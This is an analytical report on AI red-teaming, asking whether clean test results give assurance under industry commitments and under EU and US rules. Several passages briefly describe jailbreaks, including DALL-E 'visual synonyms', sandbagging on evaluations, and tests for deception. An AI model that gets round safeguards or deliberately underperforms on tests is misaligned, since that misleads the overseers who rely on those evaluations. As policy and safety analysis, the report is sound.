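# Red-teaming as a Source of Assurance in AI Regulation and Industry Practice

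## What is red-teaming, and why can it show failures but not their absence?

Red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm. People and software both do it, often together. Someone red-teaming a chatbot might try to make it produce weapon instructions, abuse, or a stranger's private data. Developers report the results when they release a model, legislators have begun to mention red-teaming in statutes, and government institutes run their own exercises.

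A red-teaming exercise has a clean result when the testers find no failure of the kind they sought. Developers would like to use clean results to give others assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being safe to release. How much assurance a clean result provides depends on what the testers did, and the word "red-teaming" covers a wide range of activities.

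Official definitions of red-teaming differ. The glossary entry from the US standards agency, NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes organised testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, reserves the term for third-party evaluation and treats it as one part of the testing and validation that software engineers have practised for four decades. In December 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing. Participants generally agreed that red-teaming has an adversarial element and acknowledged that the field has no best practices yet (CSET, 2025). Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already asked whether the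 practice is concrete enough to build regulatory requirements around, or too vague for anything but rallying support.

### Origins

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red team to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) credits the term to the US military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy and look for weak points in US plans. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, which was associated with the colour red.

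Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators pose as attackers of classified systems. Weissman's *Security Penetration Testing Guideline*, a handbook chapter for the US Naval Research Laboratory, explains that systems seeking any of three higher government security ratings had to undergo penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break in. AI developers followed much later. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release that November, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

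### One exercise, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's general method and its work on DALL-E 3, a later version of the image generator. The DALL-E 3 work gives a fair picture of how an exercise runs.

The organisers begin with a threat model, which describes the system, the people involved and how harm could occur. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives an example in which a malicious user asks an image editor for intimate pictures of someone who has not consented, harming the person pictured. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave priority to testers with experience relevant to misleading images and to bias in how pictures represent people. The threat model matters more than any later choice because it determines which attacks the testers try and which outputs count as harmful.

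Then the developer decides which version of the system the testers may use. An early snapshot without safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as refusal training or a filter on its outputs) lets them test the underlying model. A version with safeguards lets them attack those as well. Only the live product has all the safeguards, including account monitoring and enforcement, but by then the public can use it too.

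The testers then write prompts, examine the outputs and try again. OpenAI asks them to record each prompt with its output, the category of problem, a risk rating and usually a reason for the rating. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in several areas, including images that could be used for misinformation, images of self-harm, and sexually explicit content produced through jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards).

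Somebody has to judge these outputs. OpenAI staff check whether an existing policy covers an example and whether the example breaks it. If no policy applies, they write one or change what they want the model to do. Some judgements are easy, such as whether a system has leaked a social security number. But Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, point out that confirming that a bioweapon recipe would work takes expertise, and that people can reasonably disagree about how long attackers must keep failing before an attack counts as failed. Software also does much of the judging. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming resources found that over half of the tools that directly ran tests offered an AI model as a scorer, and it found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were. Reliability matters particularly for clean results, because a scorer that overlooks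 a harmful output records a failure as a pass.

Fixing and retesting come last. OpenAI used the testers' prompts as seeds and had its language model GPT-4 generate more like them. Requests reach DALL-E 3 through a language model, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it sufficiently before passing it on. A test set of this kind is easy to rerun on the next version. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes a performance unless teams track problems, fix them and verify that the fixes cause no new ones.

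Passing the retest shows only that the known attacks and their near relatives no longer work. This is why the course slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) include a separate step in which testers generalise a confirmed flaw and look for others like it. Removing the flaw is an optional extra. Flaws in AI systems are also harder to repair. A conventional software flaw often needs only a small change to the code, whereas Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs that fool an image classifier, for over a decade and have made little progress in defending against them. A developer can therefore block the particular attacks that testers found without fixing the underlying weakness.

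### Three activities under one name

OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* defines red-teaming as probing for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", a definition that covers quite different investigations. CSET finds the line between red-teaming and capability testing especially blurred, and says people use the terms interchangeably. The differences between these investigations matter a lot when interpreting a result that shows no failures.

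Some exercises are open-ended searches for failures nobody has listed. Red-teamers testing the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes replied in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards and an evaluation that detects departures from the preset voices. If the testers had found nothing, it would have been hard to say what they had ruled out, because the search had no stated target. A clean result would have meant that these people, with their backgrounds and in the time they had, noticed nothing they considered a problem. Fazelpour and colleagues give the example of a system that appears non-discriminatory only because the red team had not set out to test for discrimination. They also expect engineers from a rival company to find different faults in a healthcare chatbot than advocates for neglected patients would.

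Other exercises test safeguards. The testers choose a forbidden output, such as a sexually explicit picture, and look for a request that will produce it. With OpenAI's DALL-E systems, some succeeded by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content, and the company strengthened its defences before release. More recently, OpenAI has reported joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. If such a team fails, the result shows only that those attackers could not get through with the methods they used. It doesn't show what the model could do with its safeguards off. CSET suggests that testers could always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. This is a good idea because if the unguarded version also gives harmless answers, the guarded version's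 good behaviour is no evidence that the safeguard works.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, the worrying outcome is that the model succeeds. For example, scientists helped OpenAI test how well its o1 models could develop experimental protocols in biology. It is reassuring if a model cannot do such a task, but a model that can do it may also fail the test if the testers do not manage to draw the ability out. Specialists call drawing out an ability elicitation, and call the failure to do so under-elicitation. A model with its safeguards on may also refuse the task, which tells the testers little about its ability. Taking the safeguards off helps, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that early models without post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model usable as an assistant, are harder to work with and generally do not show their full abilities. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming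 with people and AI* (2024) explains that testing at that stage would also not necessarily reveal gaps in the safeguards planned for release.

### One example against every possible input

In all three activities, one example is enough to show that a system has a failure, and anyone who doubts it can look at the prompt and the output. The claim that a system has no failures covers every input it could receive, so a thousand harmless outputs can't prove it.

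The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing ordinary software can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He argued from the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There were 2 to the power 54, or about 18 quadrillion, possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users had to require that it get every one right. The problem is worse for an AI system, because a hostile user chooses inputs deliberately.

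There is an exception when the set of inputs is finite and small enough for a tester to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. For example, suppose a classifier decides whether a grid of sixteen squares, each black or white, forms the letter T. A laptop can test all 65,536 patterns in seconds. If someone has written down the right answer for each pattern, and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same pattern, then passing every test proves that the classifier has no failures.

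If a language model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible prompts exactly a hundred pieces long, about a short paragraph, has 470 digits. Real conversations run much longer. Language models also usually choose their words partly by chance, so a harmless reply to a prompt does not rule out a harmful reply to the same prompt later.

Dijkstra's solution was to reason about the program's text instead of treating the program as a black box. A programmer can read a well-structured program and reason about all its inputs at once, and Dijkstra held in *Structured programming* that a proof of correctness should rest on the text alone. This approach mostly doesn't work for language models. Programmers write source code for other people to read, but researchers still understand AI models chiefly from their inputs and outputs, as Sinha and colleagues observe, despite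 some progress on their internals. The formal analysis of neural networks has the same asymmetry between showing failures and showing their absence. A counterexample, meaning an input on which the network breaks a stated rule, is short, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Nobody knows of a comparably short form of proof that works in general for showing that no such input exists.

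Penetration testers reached the same conclusion about their own work. Geer and Harthorne wrote in *Penetration Testing* that such testing can at most prove insecurity. To prove security, testers would need a complete list of the ways a system could be insecure.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

When a search that would probably have found a failure finds none, people have reason to be more confident that none exists. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore right about proof but wrong about evidence. The increase in confidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one, which testers call its detection power. A search that was certain to find any failure proves there is none, as with the sixteen squares, and one that had no chance of finding a failure gives no reason for more confidence.

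CSET's guide to designing exercises gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. If the team gets in, the vault has a weakness, and if it stays locked, that is some evidence that the security works. But suppose the bank mainly fears that someone will persuade an employee to open the door, and it has sent the team in with lockpicks and rope. A vault that stays locked is then decent evidence about burglars but almost no evidence about the danger the bank cares about. Similarly, a few weeks of testing an AI system may be strong evidence against a failure that shows up on most prompts of some kind, but almost none against a failure that needs one odd phrase to trigger it. Sinha and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations.

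A record of what the testers tried is more useful than the outcome alone. According to the UC Davis slides, the usefulness of a penetration study comes from its documentation and conclusions, not from whether the break-in succeeded. If a clean result comes without an account of the testers, their access, their methods and the version they attacked, readers cannot estimate what the testers would have caught. The result can also become outdated, because developers keep changing models and safeguards after release. CSET calls a red-teaming result a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

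Public statements about red-teaming tend to leave out these conditions. CSET gives the example "we will red-team this AI model for safety". A company that says this is promising to try to measure how safe the model is, but its audience often takes it to mean that the model will be safe after testing. CSET concludes that red-teaming indicates how a model might fail, but people often treat that indication as a guarantee.

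## What do companies' voluntary commitments take red-teaming to show?

AI companies have made most of their promises about red-teaming voluntarily. The main ones are in three documents: a set of commitments from the White House in July 2023, another from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and an accord that President Trump signed with six technology executives in September 2026. None of them is legally binding. The useful questions about each are whether the companies promise to test, whether a model has to pass anything, who judges the results, and what happens if the testers find nothing.

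### Testing without a pass mark

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, and red-teaming is the first. Companies promised to test models themselves and to draw on independent experts for every major public release. They also promised to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models' ability to use tools and copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias. But the commitment covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

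The promise to test is fairly specific, but it sets no standard that a model must meet. The introduction gives companies a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public, and explains that this means testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, assessing the risks and publishing the results. A company could do all of this, find and publish a serious problem, and still release the model without making it safe.

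The sixth commitment comes closest to setting a pass mark. Companies promised to publish the results of adversarial testing that they had done to evaluate a model's "fitness for deployment". But the White House text doesn't specify what results would make a model fit, so each company decides for itself, and members of the public who read its report have no required standard to compare the results with.

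Two other passages are in tension. In the first commitment, companies agree that robust red-teaming is essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI". In the fourth, they recognise that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", and they promise prizes or bounties for outsiders who find them. The passages are consistent if red-teaming is a way of improving a product. Testers find some faults, developers fix them, and bounty hunters catch some of the rest, which is a modest reason for more confidence. The phrase about fitness requires more, because a company that calls a model fit after a clean result must be treating that result as evidence about faults nobody found. The signatories also acknowledged that safety evaluation, including red-teaming, was still an open area of scientific inquiry.

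The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covering much the same issues came into force, and the Biden administration called them a first step towards binding obligations.

### A line that the company draws and judges

At Seoul, sixteen companies went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, G42, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu among them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

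Red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" appears there in a list of current best practices that the companies promised to follow. Importantly, the commitments also add risk thresholds. Each company promised to define the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. It would continue to develop or release a model only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those levels. If nothing could keep the risk below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

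A company now has a standard to meet, but the standard applies to the company's own estimate of risk and doesn't require any particular test result. The company considers the results of internal and outside evaluations "as appropriate". It also sets the thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate, and decides whether a model has crossed them. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments.

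In the Seoul text, companies commit to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and to proceed only if they assess that risks would stay below it. A clean test result may satisfy the first commitment but not the second. Suppose that three days of testing reveal no sign that a model can help someone make a weapon. The company can say that, as far as it knows, the model has not breached the threshold, and release it on that basis. To conclude that the risk will stay below the threshold, however, the company needs a reason to think so. Three days of testing may not provide one, and without it the company could not release the model. Because the signatories accepted both wordings, whether a clean result is enough for release depends in practice on their own frameworks.

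### How "not shown" becomes "below the threshold"

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has drafted an example framework for a fictional developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is not a recommendation, and METR does not believe that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. But it does show how such a framework works, and its treatment of hacking is a good illustration.

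The developer starts from the harms it fears, such as damage to critical infrastructure or large-scale theft of data. Because nobody can measure those harms before release, the developer describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For cyberattacks, the threshold is the ability to carry out damaging attacks autonomously, at no greater cost than hiring human experts. Developers cannot test this on real targets, so METR's draft substitutes a set of hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours each. A model reaches the threshold if, after elicitation, it solves such challenges with 50% reliability.

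Before developing a model at this level, the company must be able to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. Neither duty applies to a model that scores lower.

To base a decision on a low score, the developer has to reverse these substitutions. It infers from the model's poor performance on the challenges that the model lacks the ability, and then that the feared harm is not much more likely. Either inference can fail, because the testers did not draw out the model's full ability or because the challenges leave out something the model is good at, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Yet nobody at the company has to argue that the model cannot carry out attacks. If the tests do not show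 the ability, the company places the model in the framework's lower tier and proceeds as if the ability were absent.

Chance also makes scores less reliable for models near the threshold. Suppose a model would solve exactly half of all such challenges, which is enough to reach the threshold, and testers give it twenty. If each attempt is independent, it will solve nine or fewer about 41% of the time, and a developer who reads the score literally will place it below the threshold. Setting the alarm at six solved challenges would cut the chance of missing this model to about 2%, but a much weaker model, one that solves only 30% of such challenges, would then set off the alarm more often than not.

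METR's draft calls for safety margins of this sort. It also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and lighter tests on various occasions, including each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles. All of these measures make the developer more likely to notice a dangerous ability, but they don't change what happens when it notices none.

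A clean result for one model can even count toward the next. Under the draft, a developer can skip some reassessments and need not give outside evaluators access to a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". This saves effort when the earlier model was examined thoroughly, but if it passed because its tests were weak, the mistake carries over to the newer model.

### When a company cannot rule it out

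Companies have sometimes applied stronger safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks in which one threshold concerns help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold is roughly the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule the ability out, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level.

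In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, neither company could treat its model as safe merely because it had not been proved dangerous. Under this rule, a weak test does not help a developer, who needs evidence good enough to rule out the dangerous ability. The stricter of the two Seoul wordings seems to require the same.

The protection is limited, though, because the company still decides how much doubt is enough, and doubt usually begins when a model's scores rise. Anthropic became uncertain because its models were getting better at the relevant tasks. If testers fail to draw out an ability, the scores stay low, nobody becomes uncertain, and the ordinary default still applies. Precaution therefore works well when results are alarming but inconclusive, and much less well when they are reassuring because the tests were poor. Companies also find it easier to add filters and security as a precaution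 than to withhold a product.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under that promise, work was supposed to stop if testing found that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards in place. The company can now continue after such a finding, so test results have less bearing on whether work goes ahead.

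This change could even benefit testing. Researchers who know that a bad result will halt the company have a strong reason to hope for a clean one, so they may search less hard. A company that can publish bad results and keep working might publish more of them. But readers then have to look at how the company responded to those results, because its continued work no longer implies that the tests went well. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic and the other signatories made at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, although they reserved the freedom to change their approaches if they publicly explained why.

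### The 2026 accord checks the controls

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing, although both companies had signed at Seoul. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, reproduces most of the accord's wording from a post on Truth Social, the president's social network.

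The signatories agreed to four layers of "controls and audits". Each company will run internal controls during training and deployment to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as people intend. The signatories specifically mentioned hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

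The four layers do not mention red-teaming or require a company to run any test before release. A company might well use red-teaming as one of its controls, but the outside auditor then checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which concerns the company's procedures more than the model.

Suppose a company tests its models every month for the ability to break into other computers, and an auditor confirms that staff ran the test on schedule, kept records and told their managers about every alarm. If the test is too weak to reveal the ability, it will find nothing even when it runs as intended, and the auditor's report will add no evidence about what the models can do. The accord allows, but does not require, a broader audit that asks whether the test is strong enough for its purpose.

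Checking companies' controls still has some value, because under the earlier commitments readers mostly had to trust that companies did what they described. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points to the principle, familiar from finance and other regulated industries, that managers should not be the only people judging whether their own controls work. But the accord gives an outsider little to judge against. It contains no technical standards for the audit, names no auditors, gives no federal agency the job of supervising and has no penalties. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, also notes the lack of a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

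Companies therefore do not have to pass anything, and a bad audit has no consequence for release beyond the duty to fix the problem. The strongest promise in the text is that companies will ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". No finite amount of testing could establish that outcome. As with the 2023 commitments, part of the expected benefit is confidence. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote the next day that the accord should make people more confident that the technology would work as intended. Whether people should be more confident depends on the audits, which had not begun.

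On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The firm contrasts the accord's light approach with a June 2026 order in which Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release.

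Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The companies will write the standards themselves, and the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. None of the dates concerns the release of a model.

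The choice of auditor also remains open. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her company sells AI assessments.

### How far companies have kept their promises

None of the three documents created a body to check whether companies comply. Outsiders have had to work this out themselves, often from what the companies tell them.

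At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute the promised access. Companies made the Seoul commitments within a month of that report.

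By late 2025 outside testing had become more common, though it varied a lot between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight companies against the Code of Practice's standards for outside evaluation. OpenAI named the most testers, nine for GPT-5, including METR, the UK institute and its American counterpart. Some of them could use a version without safeguards. Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the UK institute and Apollo Research, which both examined misaligned behaviour such as deception. Google DeepMind and xAI reported using outside testers but did not name them. For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the Future of Life Institute recorded "Not Mentioned".

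Outsiders may have tested those models, but the entry means that the public had no account of such testing to examine, even though Meta had promised external red-teaming at Seoul. The entries for the other companies are weakened by their sourcing, because the institute took many of the details from a survey that the companies filled in themselves.

The review is most informative about who judges the testers' findings. Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI let testers check its summaries of their work for accuracy but made the final decision about what to include in its system card, the document it publishes with a model. Testers could publish independently after release if they ran their tests on the public version, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. These arrangements matter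 most when no failures are reported, because readers cannot tell whether the testers found none or the company left out findings it thought too minor.

The length and timing of outside testing also varied. xAI reported giving an outside tester more than five weeks of continuous access. For GPT-5, the longest access period was between two and three weeks, and outside testing finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff. This did not break the 2023 commitments, which concern public releases, but the outside testers' findings came too late to inform the decision on internal use.

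A more recent case shows how little time a company can allow. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report from around the time of the accord, describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra before its public release. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and received only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the rush to the companies having all the bargaining power.

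None of the commitments specifies how long external testers should have, so OpenAI could give SecureBio four days for testing and still keep its promises.

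## Does the law treat a clean test as evidence of safety?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York treat a model as safe just because a test found nothing wrong with it. They require some developers to search for dangers, or to publish how they searched and what they found. A clean result still helps a company under these rules, mainly as evidence in its argument for releasing the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it can also reduce the testing needed for a later model.

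### The EU's duty to search

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Roughly, these are the most advanced models, whose abilities create risks that could spread across the EU and harm public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the duties of their providers, the companies that place them on the market. Paragraph 1(a) requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

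These words state the purpose of the testing but set no pass mark. A provider that tests its model properly and finds ten serious problems has complied with paragraph 1(a) as fully as one that finds none. But the purpose does rule out some tests. A provider that only checked whether its model would swear at users might have a clean result and a record of adversarial testing, but it could hardly claim to have been looking for systemic risks. Compliance therefore depends more on the quality of the testing than on its outcome, and the duty to document gives regulators a record by which to judge that quality.

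A clean result doesn't end the provider's duties. Under paragraph 1(b), the provider must separately assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" from developing, selling or using the model, which can include risks that didn't show up in a test. If testers fail to get hacking help from a model, but the provider knows that customers will soon connect it to much better tools, the provider still has to consider what the model might do with those tools.

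### Following a code is not the same as meeting a standard

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply. A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request. Providers that meet one get a "presumption of conformity" for the obligations it covers, so regulators start by assuming they have complied. A provider that uses neither route must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

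The Act attaches the presumption to standards, not to codes. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's commentary published by Technology's Legal Edge, makes the same point about the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Code's objectives state that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore find that a company had broken Article 55 even if it had followed every measure in the Code.

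In practice the gap may be smaller, because the European Commission has told companies that if they sign the Code, its enforcement will focus on whether they follow it. This should make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork. The arrangement resembles a presumption of compliance, although the Commission can still investigate further.

Even the stronger legal presumption would only let regulators assume that a company had done the testing, assessment and mitigation the standard required, not that the model was harmless.

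### What the Code adds to the bare duty

The safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. The chapter is voluntary, but it is the most detailed official account so far of what a company should do before relying on a clean test result.

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. Red-teaming is one of the example methods listed, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. The stated aim of open-ended testing is to understand the risk better.

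Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The glossary suggests many ways to show accuracy in the test setting. One is to measure "statistical power", which is close to detection power, the number that readers of a clean result most need. But a signatory can show accuracy in other ways, without estimating how often its tests would miss a dangerous model.

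Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to use elicitation techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately performing worse in a test). At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the company's risk scenario, and give the model tools like those it is expected to have in use.

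Requiring testers to match the attackers in the scenario is a sensible minimum because it ties the test to the danger. If the scenario involves criminals who can retrain a model on their own data, testers who only type questions into a chat window have not met the requirement, even if they find no problems. The weakness is that the company writes the scenario. A company that imagines unskilled attackers will need only unskilled testers, so someone reading the result would want to see the scenario first.

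Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower its scores. At least 20 business days for an evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods, but SecureBio received only four for OpenAI's Astra.

### From a test result to a decision

Under Measure 4.1, signatories must set measurable tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Each signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin that must allow for under-elicitation, abilities that improve after the assessment, safeguards that attackers get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been.

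A record of how far past tests underestimated a company's models can change a decision. For example, a company's testers might score several older models at about 30% on a set of hacking challenges, and outsiders might later get the same models to 45%. If the company's tier begins at 50% and a new model scores 40%, the model appears to be below the line. Adding a 15-point margin for the earlier underestimates brings it to 55%, which is above the line. A company that kept no record of those underestimates would not make this correction.

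The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify how wide it should be. It settles the ambiguity in the Seoul commitments, where one wording let a company proceed if it had not found a breach. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can't determine that, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Not finding a breach is therefore not enough, although the company makes the determination using criteria it wrote.

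A simple test is sometimes enough. Signatories to the Code recognise in its preamble that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with something less advanced. If a small model can't answer basic chemistry questions even after skilled people have retrained it to answer them, an expensive laboratory study isn't needed to show that it can't help a chemist make a new weapon.

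Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or retraining that removes a model's refusals. Under Appendix 3.3, the breadth and depth of testing must match how much the company's judgement depends on the safeguards working. A filter that can be bypassed matters little if the model is too weak to help with an attack. If the model could help and only the filter prevents it, the whole case for release depends on a clean test of the filter, so the company should test it much harder.

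Testers must also consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective. This matters because attackers share methods and keep trying after release, while a red team stops when its contract ends. The Code does not specify how many testers or hours are needed, so "sufficiently robust" remains a judgement, and two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

### A justification with conditions attached

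Measure 7.2 requires a signatory to justify in writing why the risks are acceptable, including the margins it used. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a clean result, these might include a new jailbreaking method, a new tool for the model, or the discovery of a flaw in the test.

The Code's best protection against stale results is probably Measure 7.6, which requires a signatory to update its report when one of the stated conditions occurs. The signatory must also update the report if evaluation methods materially improve, because an earlier clean result may then come from a test that experts no longer trust. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, an updated report at least every six months.

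The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials see whether a low score came from real incapacity or from a problem such as a broken tool or repeated refusals. Five samples will often reveal a problem that affects most attempts but will usually miss a rare one. If a bug spoiled one attempt in twenty, five random samples would include a spoiled one only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

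A signatory must give the AI Office its report by the time it places the model on the market, but it need not wait for a reply or approval. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version with its justification. In that case, the public may be using the model before officials have seen the tests on which its release depended. Signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

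Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluation, with two exemptions. The first is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is for companies that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. Such a company must treat the lack of outside evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rightly prevents it from counting the absence of outside findings in its favour.

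### An exemption for models with "no known differences"

The exemption for similar models works the other way. Appendix 2 lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model", and the new model qualifies if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model's scores on light benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a minor amount. There must also be "no known differences" between the two, in features such as architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

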